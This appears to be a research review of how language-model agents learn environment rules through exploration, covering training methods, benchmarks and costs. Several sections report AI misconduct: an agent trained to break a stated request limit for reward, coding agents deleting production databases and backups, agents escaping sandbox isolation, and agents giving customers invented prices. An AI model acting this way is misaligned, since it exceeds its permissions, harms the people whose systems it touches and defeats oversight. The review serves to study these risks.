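### One attempt or 128

The clearest results come from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The agent submits a complete program, sees the test results, and can revise the program within a four-round limit.

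| Success on 165 problems | Qwen2.5-72B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-72B, pass@128 | Llama3-70B, pass@1 | Llama3-70B, pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 10.0% | 33.9% | 7.4% | 24.8% |
| GRPO | 20.5% | 37.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% |
| LEAFE | 17.1% | 47.9% | 14.1% | 33.9% |

With the Qwen model, LEAFE solved 79 problems at least once in 128 attempts, and GRPO solved 61. But on a single attempt, LEAFE would solve about 28 problems on average and GRPO about 34, so the GRPO model is the better choice when only one attempt is allowed.

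A model's pass@1 can fall while its pass@128 rises if it spreads its successes over more problems. In an invented example with two problems, one model solves the first problem 41% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 is 20.5% and its pass@128 is 50%. Another model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 4% of the time, so its pass@1 is 17% and its pass@128 is nearly 100%. This second model has the higher pass rate once each model gets at least four attempts per problem.

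Those extra solutions are useful only to someone who can make many attempts and recognise a correct one, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. A customer-service agent can't cancel the same flight 128 times to see which attempt was right. Rare successes may still help such an agent later, because GRPO can reinforce them. A problem with a 4% success rate produces at least one success in about 28% of groups of eight, while a problem the model never solves produces none. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether more reinforcement learning after LEAFE would improve pass@1.

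The training ran in the opposite order, with the LEAFE model in the table starting from the GRPO model, so the comparison shows what LEAFE adds to GRPO. Without GRPO first, LEAFE reached 11.2% at pass@1 and 40.0% at pass@128 with the Qwen model. It solved five more problems than GRPO with 128 attempts, but far fewer with one.

The trade-off doesn't always occur. With Llama3-70B, LEAFE was slightly ahead on a single attempt too. In tests of two smaller models on WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, LEAFE beat GRPO at pass@128 in all eight pairings of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 10.4 points, and at pass@1 in four. The largest gain was in Sokoban, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% with LEAFE and 68.0% with GRPO at pass@128, and 64.6% and 58.2% at pass@1. LEAFE's ability to return to an early move should matter most in a game where early mistakes are permanent.

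Part of the benefit comes from the model rehearsing its own successes. On ScienceWorld, the same model solved 57.3% of tasks within 128 attempts after GRPO. Rehearsal alone raised this to 59.3%, and adding the corrected actions raised it to 62.0%, a further four tasks out of 150.

Choosing where to restart seems to make the search more productive. On CodeContests, with the same number of attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5-72B solved 54.3% of problems by returning to earlier steps with advice, 49.5% by repeatedly revising its latest program, and 48.7% by starting afresh each time. But none of the comparisons includes an agent that returns to a random step with the same advice, so they don't show how much choosing the step well helps.

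LEAFE needs an environment that a program can reset and replay, and Ge and colleagues expect the method to work less well when feedback is vague or delayed. For example, ALFWorld's message "Nothing happens" gives the agent little to write advice about.

### How often does an agent find its own mistake?

In a method that Zhu and colleagues call FAULT, the agent lists its errors after each attempt. Each entry must name a step and quote from it exactly, and a program discards entries whose quotes don't match. The method estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, then divides a penalty among the steps the agent named.

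This gives the agent something to learn from even when every attempt fails. Suppose all four attempts at the Sokoban puzzle fail after ten moves each, and only the bad push gets a penalty, of 0.4. A simplified version of the calculation takes each move's reward minus its penalty, then subtracts the average of that value over all forty moves, which is −0.01. The bad push scores −0.39 and each of the other 39 moves scores +0.01. GRPO would have given all forty moves a score of zero.

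As a check on whether FAULT penalises the right steps, a separate language model went through 300 failed ALFWorld attempts and marked in each the earliest step whose correction would probably have led to success. The step FAULT penalised most was the marked one in 82 attempts. Failed attempts run to the limit of 30 steps, so a random guess would match about 10 times. GiGPO, a method that compares attempts passing through the same state, matched 21 times and usually picked a step later than the marked one. GRPO can't single out a step, because it scores every step in an attempt equally.

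Even this partial success at finding errors went with much better performance.

| Qwen3-4B on unseen ALFWorld tasks | Success |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 49.3% |
| GRPO, after training to diagnose errors | 71.6% |
| GiGPO, after training to diagnose errors | 80.6% |
| FAULT | 91.0% |

More than half of the gain from 49.3% to 91.0% came from an initial stage, before FAULT assigned any penalties. In that stage, the model learned to reproduce error diagnoses written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The agent diagnoses its own attempts only afterward, so FAULT still relies partly on a teacher. An earlier design that spread the penalty over every step scored 77.6%, which suggests that it matters which steps are penalized, although the two versions differed in other ways. The judge that marked the decisive steps was a language model and may have been wrong about some of them.

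When breaking a constraint gets an action rejected, the record shows which action it was, so the agent needs no diagnosis to find the mistake. *TRCA* (2026) uses this by scoring each action on what it changed in the environment, with a separate criterion for invalid actions. This lets it reward or penalise individual steps without a successful attempt for comparison. But pushing a box into a corner is a valid move, and the agent can recognise it as a mistake only if it knows which ways a box can't be moved.

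### When practice teaches mistakes

Training an agent on a random sample of its own attempts teaches it almost nothing. If it reaches for a third object in 40% of its attempts, about 40% of the sample will include that mistake, and the rate will stay about the same after training. If only 30% of the successful attempts include it, training on those alone lowers the rate towards 30%. The rate won't fall to zero, because a rejected grab wastes only a step and many attempts succeed despite it, and a mistake that doesn't affect the outcome at all will stay as common as it was.

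An agent that copies a whole attempt learns the errors as well as the recoveries. If the robot at the fridge reaches for the milk five times with full hands before it walks to the sink, the record contains five examples of the mistake and one of the recovery. Lauffer and colleagues avoided this by training only on the expert's part of each software repair, but an agent working alone has no expert to supply that part.

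*LAM SIMULATOR* (Hoang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) limits this problem with two filters. Its agents explore tasks that require software tools. A program keeps an attempt only if its final answer matches a known one and the agent fixed any tool error in its next action. Each model then trains on 500 of its own surviving attempts. On CRMArena, a set of customer-management tasks, GPT-4o improved from 62.3% to 86.4% and GPT-4o-mini from 18.5% to 67.8%.

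Most of the improvement from training depended on the answer check. On ToolBench, a large collection of web tools, the open model Mixtral-8x7B solved 16.0% of tasks in unfamiliar categories before training and 38.5% after it, but only 19.0% when trained without the check. A language model was a poor substitute for the check. When Hoang and colleagues used one to judge the attempts on CRMArena, GPT-4o reached 76.8% and GPT-4o-mini 45.5%.

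The agents also learned more about what the tools accept. In 200 sampled situations, a 7-billion-parameter model made 55 errors in tool arguments before training and 12 afterwards. It invented slightly more tool names after training, 12 compared with 8 before, perhaps because many of its earlier calls were too malformed to tell which tool it meant. Hoang and colleagues say the corrected errors in the training data taught the agents to recover from mistakes, but they didn't compare training on these attempts with training on the same number of error-free ones.

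Without such filters, an agent's own failures can do harm even when they carry a label. Wang, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model of the same kind as the one they were training. With 2,000 successes, adding these failures lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 52.7%. With 5,000 successes, the drop was larger, from 64.2% to 58.0%. GPT-3.5's failures probably contained more steps worth imitating.

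Hoang and colleagues' rule that the next action must fix the error works well for a tool call with a wrong argument, which the agent can correct and send again. It works less well for the robot at the fridge, which has to walk to the sink, put something down, and come back before it can get the milk. A filter that requires a successful grab right after the failed one would discard this good recovery.

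## Can an agent discover the constraints of an environment that no expert has shown it?

An agent that practises a task learns about the constraints it runs into and has no reason to look for others. A robot that fetches cups all day may never try the cupboard under the sink, so it won't know that the cupboard is locked until someone asks for something inside. It could instead look around and try things before it starts work. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly language models do this and found that training two models on task success made them explore less.

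### Counting what an agent finds

Their measure, exploration checkpoint coverage (ECC), starts from a list of M things to find in an environment. A program draws up the list from the simulator's internal state. It includes locations, objects and affordances, which are actions that work on a particular thing, such as opening a drawer. The agent then explores without a task, and its coverage is

ECC = (1/M) Σ 1[c_i ∈ τ],

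where the term in the sum is 1 if checkpoint c_i turns up in the exploration record τ, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a kitchen has ten checkpoints: three locations (table, sink, fridge), four objects (cup, plate, glass, milk) and three affordances (grabbing the cup, putting it in the sink, opening the fridge). The robot walks to the table, sees the cup, plate and glass, and picks up the first two. It reaches for the glass and the simulator rejects the action. It then walks to the sink and puts the cup in it. So far it has found two locations, three objects and two affordances, so its coverage is 7/10. Going to the fridge and opening it would add the other three.

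The rejected grab didn't increase coverage, although it was the only action that revealed the two-object limit. An affordance counts only when the action succeeds, so an agent can reach full coverage without ever having an action rejected. Ye and colleagues' general definition allows constraints as checkpoints, but their lists contain only locations, objects and affordances. High coverage is therefore indirect evidence that an agent knows what it can't do.

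### Why practice at tasks narrows the search

An agent gets the same reward for completing a task whether or not it learned anything else along the way. If all the training tasks come from one simulator, the agent can also absorb that simulator's rules into its weights, and exploring then only wastes steps. Not exploring is a sensible habit during training, but it becomes a bad one when the agent enters a new environment whose rules it hasn't learned.

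Ye and colleagues gave each model up to 100 steps to explore ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting items from hidden recipes. Each model then summarized what it had found. Qwen3-4B attempted the tasks with that summary in its prompt and no further training.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Effect of its summary on task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
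| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Qwen2.5-7B found less after task training largely because it stopped sooner, after about 9 steps on average instead of 50. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent looked at the room once and replied "done". Part of the drop may be only because such an agent doesn't know what to do with an instruction that contains no task. But Qwen3-4B explored ALFWorld for longer after task training, 36 steps instead of 19, and still found slightly less.

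### Paying the agent to look around

Ye and colleagues tested a remedy that mixes two kinds of attempt in GRPO training. Five in six attempts are at ordinary tasks and are rewarded for success. The sixth has no task and is rewarded for coverage. If four explorations cover 70%, 50%, 50% and 30% of the checkpoints, they score about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Because coverage comes in degrees, the rewards within a group of explorations will often differ even when the agent is still too weak to complete any task.

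These are average success rates over the three environments, with and without an exploration phase before the task.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-7B, no exploring | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, no exploring | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task success | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
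| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Adding the coverage reward improved results by 2.5 and 3.3 points even when the agent went straight to the task. Exploring first added another 2.2 and 2.3 points, though it also gave the agent extra steps in the environment. The first gain may come from better reactions to errors. In failed attempts, 63.4% of actions were repeats for the agent trained only on the task reward, compared with 24.9% for the agent trained on both rewards. Their error recovery rates were 0% and 20.1%, respectively.

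In the bedroom where the other agent had stopped at once, the agent with both rewards used 49 steps and reached 87% coverage. It picked up a book, then tried to take a laptop and failed. It put the book back, later tried the laptop again, and succeeded. This is close to the controlled experiments described earlier, in which only one condition changes at a time. ALFWorld gives no reason when it rejects an action, but comparing the two attempts suggests that holding the book was the obstacle. The agent's summary listed the rules that it can hold only one object at a time, must be at a container to take something from it, and must open a drawer to see inside.

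### When a quick look does harm

Summaries from all five open-model explorers in the first table lowered the success of the agent that used them. Even the better-trained explorer's summary lowered success when the explorer was limited to ten steps. A brief look produces an incomplete description, and the acting agent may rely on it instead of checking for itself. The average losses were small, between 0.7 and 2.2 points, but exploring also took extra steps.

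The ratio of tasks to explorations in training also matters. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B did best with the five-to-one ratio. When the ratio was reversed, exploring before a task lowered its success rate from 79.5% to 73.2%.

An agent with low coverage can still know some of the constraints. The agent that replied "done" in the bedroom scored zero, yet its summary correctly stated that the robot can carry only one object. It hadn't tested this, so the rule must have come from its prompt or its training. Such a guess is useful if the new home follows the usual rules and misleading if it doesn't.

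### Rewards for novelty and advice from memory

A coverage reward requires a list of everything worth finding, which a real website or kitchen doesn't come with. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty instead. Its method, EMPO², compares each state with those the agent has already seen and adds a reward of 1/n, where n is the number of similar states, so the reward shrinks as a state becomes more familiar.

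After each attempt, the agent also writes itself a tip, for example that a circuit still lacked its battery connection. During training it sometimes acts with up to ten relevant tips in its prompt, so its probability of choosing action a in state s on task u is π(a | s, u, tips). Some updates remove the tips and adjust π(a | s, u), raising it after good attempts and lowering it after bad ones. LEAFE also trains on the better action without the advice that led to it, but it doesn't use low-scoring attempts to lower probabilities.

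In tests without tips, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with EMPO² averaged 75.9 on ScienceWorld, where scores run from −100 to 100, compared with 33.2 when trained with ordinary GRPO. EMPO² did better on 17 of the 18 tasks listed. In one task, the agent must turn on a red light bulb that isn't in the room. The GRPO agent kept trying to focus on the missing bulb instead of searching for it, and it scored 15.1 on this type of task, compared with 94.3 for EMPO². On WebShop, EMPO² solved 76.9% of tasks and GRPO solved 66.1%. GiGPO, which has no memory, solved 75.2%, and the difference between it and EMPO² is well within the variation between training runs.

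Much of this improvement is in finding things and finishing procedures. Most of the published tips describe what the agent had failed to do, and few state a general rule about what the environment forbids.

### Copying an expert who explores

Expert data can teach exploration if the expert explores, but experts usually don't. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that turning to the next page of results, going back and returning to the start together made up about 0.1% of all actions in human demonstrations in WebShop. A model that cloned the demonstrations never took these actions, and with three methods that added further training, including ETO, they made up about 1% of actions or less. An agent that never opens a second page can't learn from reward that the second page sometimes has a better product.

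Their method, SAFARI, has two stages:

- GPT-4o works through the tasks with its history laid out as a tree, so that it can mark a branch as a dead end and return to an earlier point. For each task, the team picks the attempt with the highest reward after a penalty for length, and keeps it only if it fully succeeded. A smaller model briefly trains on these attempts, detours included.
- At states from the teacher's attempts, the smaller model proposes its own action. Another model plays on from both actions several times to estimate which leads to more reward. Direct preference optimisation then favours the better one, whether that means exploring further or getting on with the task.

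SAFARI had a higher average reward than the best competing method in all six comparisons, which covered two models and three environments. The relative gains ranged from 3.5% to 18.4% and averaged about 10%, the bottom of the 10% to 15% range that the paper gives.

On WebShop, copying the teacher's exploration alone barely raised Llama-3-8B's average reward, from 0.627 with cloning of human demonstrations to 0.632. Its best reward in five attempts rose more, from 0.637 to 0.795. The model had learned to find better products but not when to stop looking. The second stage raised the average to 0.721.

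Guan and colleagues also report that exploration helps most on hard tasks, where reward rose from 0.23 to 0.45, and hurts slightly on easy ones, where it fell from 1.00 to 0.89. But they judged difficulty by the competing method's score. SAFARI could not do better on tasks where that method had a perfect score, and almost any other agent would look better on the tasks where that method did worst. Over all 198 tasks, reward rose from 0.70 to 0.72.

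### Keeping the rules outside the weights

An agent can also write down what it discovers, without changing its weights. Liu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, did this with GPT-4o on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on five realistic websites. After each task, the model extracts two kinds of note from the record: descriptions of pages, with their addresses and likely uses, and procedures, such as the steps for posting to a forum. Before the next task, it selects up to five notes of each kind and adds them to its prompt.

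| Source of the notes | Tasks solved | Extra input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% | none |
| Human demonstrations on other tasks | 33.4% | 5.8% |
| The agent's own earlier tasks | 33.2% | 11.2% |
| Both | 36.7% | 17.3% |

The third row comes closest to an environment that no expert has shown the agent. Starting with no notes, the agent gained about as much from its own experience as from demonstrations. Nobody told it which attempts had succeeded. In a separate test, restricting the notes to successful attempts raised the result only from 31.4% to 33.5%.

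With notes, the agent could no longer solve 7% of the types of forum task it had solved without them, though it gained many more types than it lost. Liu, Si and colleagues also say that random exploration produces poor notes and that the method needs records of an agent pursuing a goal. A shopper who clicks at random, for example, may never get far enough into a refund request to discover that the form rejects a missing order number.

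### What happens when the environment changes

Suppose the robot has learned that it can hold two objects, and it moves to a household where it must be empty-handed before every grasp.

| Where the agent keeps the rule | Cost while nothing changes | Cost after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In its weights | none after training | the old habit may persist until further training |
| In written notes | a longer prompt | the note misleads the agent until something corrects it |
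| Nowhere, so it explores each time | many steps before the task | the same steps again |

Notes are the easiest to correct because a person or program can delete one line, but something first has to detect that the line is out of date. Contextual Experience Replay adds new notes and tries to avoid duplicates, but none of its modules checks whether an old note is still true.

A robot that moves to a household with a tighter limit finds out when its attempt to pick up a second object is rejected. If it moves from the one-object household to the two-object one, it keeps carrying one object at a time. Every action works, so it never learns that it could carry more. Its old rule is another case of the cautious hypothesis from action-model learning, and only a deliberate test would overturn it.

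Exploring afresh avoids outdated rules, but it can take many steps. In ALFWorld, the agent that took 49 steps to explore a bedroom needed only seven to cool a mug and put it on a coffee machine in another home. If it explored that thoroughly for every task, it would use most of its steps on exploring. But ten tasks in the same room could share the summary from one exploration.

Ye and colleagues tested agents in altered versions of ALFWorld, with moved objects, added distractors or changed preconditions. The task-trained agent did much worse in these versions. When it explored first, the agent trained on both rewards had the highest success and the smallest drop. Some of the precondition changes were mild. For example, a container that is normally open started closed, which changes the environment's state more than its rules.

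Liu, Kim and colleagues moved agents to new ScienceWorld tasks and let them collect tips without changing their weights. Agents trained with EMPO² improved within ten rounds, by an average of 136% across three such moves. GRPO agents with the same kind of memory were erratic and sometimes did worse than the original model. Liu, Kim and colleagues call these findings preliminary, but they suggest that an agent needs both a memory and training in how to use it.

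### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games on coloured grids, tests discovery more directly. The player gets no instructions and has to work out from its own moves what each action does and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had found nearly 90% of the checkpoints in the household, science and crafting environments. Thorough exploration of environments that resemble its training text evidently didn't prepare a model for ones unlike anything in that text.

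Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups (ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). ARC Prize's leaderboard, which seems to list each model's best result on any setup, has Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%.

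The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long. With little reasoning per move, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move. A model can therefore score low because it lost track of a rule it had already found, as well as because it never found the rule.

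The high scores do show that a model can learn an unfamiliar environment's rules while using it, without demonstrations or changes to its weights. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a version of the test that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze with guards and moving patrols, then added rules for combat and for patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

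A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still have wrong beliefs about many actions it never tried. Finishing a level requires knowing only the constraints that affect some route to the goal, and the score penalises extra actions, including those that would test the other constraints. Coverage has the opposite bias, since it rewards finding things whether or not they are useful.

The games are also easier to learn by trial and error than most workplaces. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, so a single rejected action is good evidence of a constraint, and finishing a level confirms that the model understood enough. An airline's booking tool may accept the wrong baggage charge, so a completed booking doesn't confirm that the model understood the rules, and experimenting in a live system can do damage.

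Smaller models are far behind on this test. On the ARC Prize leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from given examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where it must produce its own evidence. Differences in setup may explain part of that gap. The exploration training described above used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a coverage or novelty reward would add to a frontier model that already explores well.

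## What does exploration fail to reveal, and what does it cost?

An exploring agent learns about a constraint only if breaking it has an effect the agent can observe, and undercharging for baggage has no such effect. Exploration also takes time and requires a way to undo each trial, since trials that can't be undone can do lasting damage.

### What an agent sees when it breaks a rule

| What follows the action | Example | What a single try shows |
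| --- | --- | --- |
| An explicit error | grabbing a third object with both hands full | the action fails, and perhaps why |
| A silent failure | submitting a web form with a wrong entry | the form seems to have gone through |
| A delayed effect | pushing a Sokoban box into a corner | the push works |
| No signal | undercharging a passenger for baggage | the action works |

An agent can sometimes detect a silent failure by opening the saved form and checking its entries. This takes an extra action and works only if the website displays what it stored. Zhang and colleagues use the form as an example of why many websites offer no usable reward.

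Delayed effects are harder to trace. In the τ-bench shop, an agent may exchange items from a delivered order only once. One customer wanted to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat, and GPT-4o exchanged one of them first. The tool accepted this and changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", which ruled out the second exchange. According to the tool's code, a second attempt returns an error that non-delivered orders cannot be exchanged. This error appears one call after the mistake, and it is misleading because the parcel has arrived and the actual obstacle is the first exchange. Early Experience returns to the expert's path after a single action, so it would have recorded the first exchange as an ordinary success.

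### Which rules do the customer-service tools enforce?

Yao and colleagues published the rulebooks for τ-bench and the code of the exchange tool, so we can compare them.

| Rule | Does the tool check it? |
| --- | --- |
| Exchange items only from delivered orders | yes |
| Swap an item only for another version of the same product | yes |
| Get an explicit "yes" from the customer before an exchange | no |
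| Never change the flights on a basic economy ticket | no |
| Keep the origin and destination when changing flights | no |
| After 24 hours, cancel an economy ticket only if the airline cancelled the flight or insurance covers the reason | no |

The exchange tool can't check whether the customer has consented, because its only inputs are the order, the items and the payment method. The airline's rulebook includes a warning to the agent that the tools don't check the rules on flight changes and cancellations.

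The score reflects some of these violations. It depends on whether the final database matches the correct one, so an agent that wrongly cancels a ticket fails the task. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that makes the right exchange without asking the customer gets full marks.

Removing the rulebook from the prompt cut GPT-4o's success on airline tasks from 33.2% to 10.8%. On shop tasks, success fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the shop's rules are closer to common sense. General knowledge is a poor substitute for arbitrary rules, and an agent won't learn most of the missing rules from the tools or the customers.

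Newer models also break rules while succeeding. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to check the successful τ-bench attempts of three models, including GPT-5 itself. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one fault. The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94%. The faults include false statements to customers, such as invented prices, so the share of successes with a forbidden action is lower. Still, a method that trains an agent on its own successful attempts would also train it on these faults. E2CL's filter checks only that a correction runs, so it would let a forbidden correction through too.

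### How reward teaches a forbidden action

Suppose an agent may make at most ten requests to an outside service, but the service doesn't enforce the limit. In each of three attempts, the agent respects the limit and completes 70% of the work. In the fourth, it makes 17 requests and completes all of it. If the reward is the amount of work done, GRPO scores the fourth attempt +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same scores it would give one success and three complete failures.

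Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, ran this kind of experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model. The instructions stated the limit, and the basic task never required breaking it.

| | Before training | Rewarded for work | Rewarded for work, with a penalty for violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
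| Work done with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training the agent only on work tasks made it better at its job and much worse at following the rule. The rule was in the prompt, so ignorance doesn't explain this. The agent had learned from experience that breaking the rule was profitable. Even when work tasks made up only a quarter of the training data, 97.9% of test attempts with a limited allowance eventually broke the limit for profit.

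The penalty subtracts 1 from the reward of any attempt that contains a violation. In the example above, the fourth attempt's reward falls from 1 to 0, and GRPO then scores that attempt −1.73 and the others +0.58. Any penalty above 0.3 would make the honest attempts score higher. With the penalty, the agent still used a larger allowance when it had one, as the last row of the table shows.

But the penalty requires someone to write a program that can detect violations. A company that has such a program could also build it into the tools, which would turn an unenforced rule into a constraint that exploration can reveal. *NOMOS* (2026) does this by converting written policies into gates that block forbidden tool calls. On airline tasks, the gates made agents more consistent. The chance of succeeding five times in a row, divided by the chance of succeeding once, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. There was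 no significant change on shop tasks. On a different benchmark, where legitimate work can look identical to an attack, the gates lowered task success by up to 76 percentage points. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) uses a gate to select training data instead. It replays each attempt's tool calls and trains on successful attempts in which the gate would have denied none.

Even an agent trained to look for violations will miss many. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to play the customer and provoke another agent into breaking its policies. One version recorded 1,914 violations per 100 conversations, but they covered only 55% of the policies. The remaining policies applied in situations that the tested agent rarely reached, often just before a change to the database.

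### Getting back to the same state

To try several actions in one state, a team has to return to that state after each trial. Ge and colleagues do this by resetting the environment and replaying the earlier actions, which works only if the same actions lead to the same state. On a command line, they often don't. ReTerm's snapshots avoid this problem but cover only what is on the machine.

A reset can also corrupt the data without anyone noticing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) found that one benchmark resets its database to compute the correct answer and never restores the agent's version. The first score is right because the program records the agent's result before the reset. But a researcher who reads the database afterwards won't see the state the agent left.

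Zhang and colleagues note that most real environments for language agents have no reliable simulator or standard way to reset. A researcher can't reset an airline's website after the agent buys a ticket. On a shared account, a colleague may change an order between two trials, so a different result may not be due to the agent's action. If a physical robot moves a cup, someone has to put it back on the table before the next trial, and the experiment ends if the cup breaks.

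### Harm in live systems

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the damage to an error in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent guessed how the storage worked, and its access tokens also reached the live system. The hosting company's interface let a single call delete the data and the backups without asking for confirmation, and because the call succeeded, the agent received no error message.

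Fortune (2025) reported a similar case, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and the backups restored only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases of damage that involved no attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count doesn't show how often damage happens because the number of agents in use is missing. The agents in these reports were doing ordinary work. Agents that try actions just to see what happens could do more harm with the same access.

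### Safer places to explore

A simulator keeps mistakes away from real data, but its rules may differ from the real ones. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the real software, has more realistic rules, but it protects other systems only if the agent can't get around the isolation. Shen cites an incident in which OpenAI agents looking for solutions to their tasks exploited weaknesses in the infrastructure, got around the network isolation and reached other companies' systems.

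Developers can also remove dangerous actions from the agent's list. The agent then can't delete a database, but it also doesn't learn what deletion does. Early Experience's ALFWorld data has the same gap, because the list of permitted actions left out the impossible ones.

Human approval helps only if the person knows more than the agent about what the action will do. In the keyboard and thermostat case, the simulated customer approved the first exchange without knowing that it would block the second. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know such rules either. Approval is also slow, since a person who spent ten seconds on each decision would need about 222 hours to approve 80,000 actions.

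Researchers faced the same problem before language-model agents existed. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, trained a neural network to predict which actions are safe in each state s. It outputs limits of the form

G(s)x ≤ h(s),

where x is the action as a list of numbers, such as motor commands. If the policy proposes an action outside the limits, the program replaces it with the closest one inside them. Suppose a robot near a wall has a predicted speed limit of 2. If the policy proposes 5, the robot moves at 2.

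The network learns from good and bad examples. With a speed limit of 2, the loss is 1 if a speed of 3 was safe, because the limit is too strict, or if a speed of 1 led to a crash, because the limit is too loose. An action counts as bad if it makes failure unavoidable, even when the crash comes later, as when a car accelerates after passing its minimum braking distance. Deciding whether the agent could still have recovered can be very hard, so Pham and colleagues used a separate learning process to estimate it.

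In simulated collision-avoidance tasks, the method reached higher rewards with less training. But it needed failures to learn from, and outside a simulator those would be real collisions. Pham and colleagues mention an earlier project that deliberately crashed a drone into objects to learn which directions were safe.

### What 80,000 trials cost

Suppose a team has 20,000 expert states and wants to try four other actions in each. That takes 80,000 executions, plus the steps needed to restore each state. If the demonstrations have L steps each and the team replays every trial from the beginning, reaching a state takes (L − 1)/2 steps on average. The total is

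20,000 × 4 × (1 + (L − 1)/2).

| Length of each demonstration | Trial actions | Replayed actions | Total | Time at one second per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 steps | 80,000 | 200,000 | 280,000 | 3.2 days |
| 50 steps | 80,000 | 1,960,000 | 2,040,000 | 23.6 days |

The first row resembles Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld data, where 3,553 demonstrations average about six steps each. A text simulator can run many copies at once, so two million steps may take little time. Saving snapshots removes the need to replay earlier steps, and a rejected action that changes nothing requires no restoring. A single robot that took a minute per trial would need 56 days of continuous work to run the 80,000 trials alone.

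Exploration may cost more or less than additional demonstrations, depending on who the expert is. In 2024, one τ-bench shop task cost Yao and colleagues $0.38 for GPT-4o as the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. Zhang and colleagues later had an open model attempt 495 such tasks four times each, and kept one successful attempt for each of 452 tasks. At the 2024 prices, those 1,980 attempts would have cost about $1,200, or $2.70 per demonstration. So when the expert is a model, saving money on demonstrations is a weak reason to explore.

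In WebShop, reflection with an eighth of the human demonstrations did about as well as cloning all 1,571. The 1,375 demonstrations it didn't use contain roughly 13,500 human actions. If the exploration data shrinks in proportion to the demonstrations, reflection needs about 2,300 trial actions and 10,000 replayed ones. The totals are similar, but a program carries out the exploration, while people have to produce the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues don't give a price for the demonstrations or the exploration.

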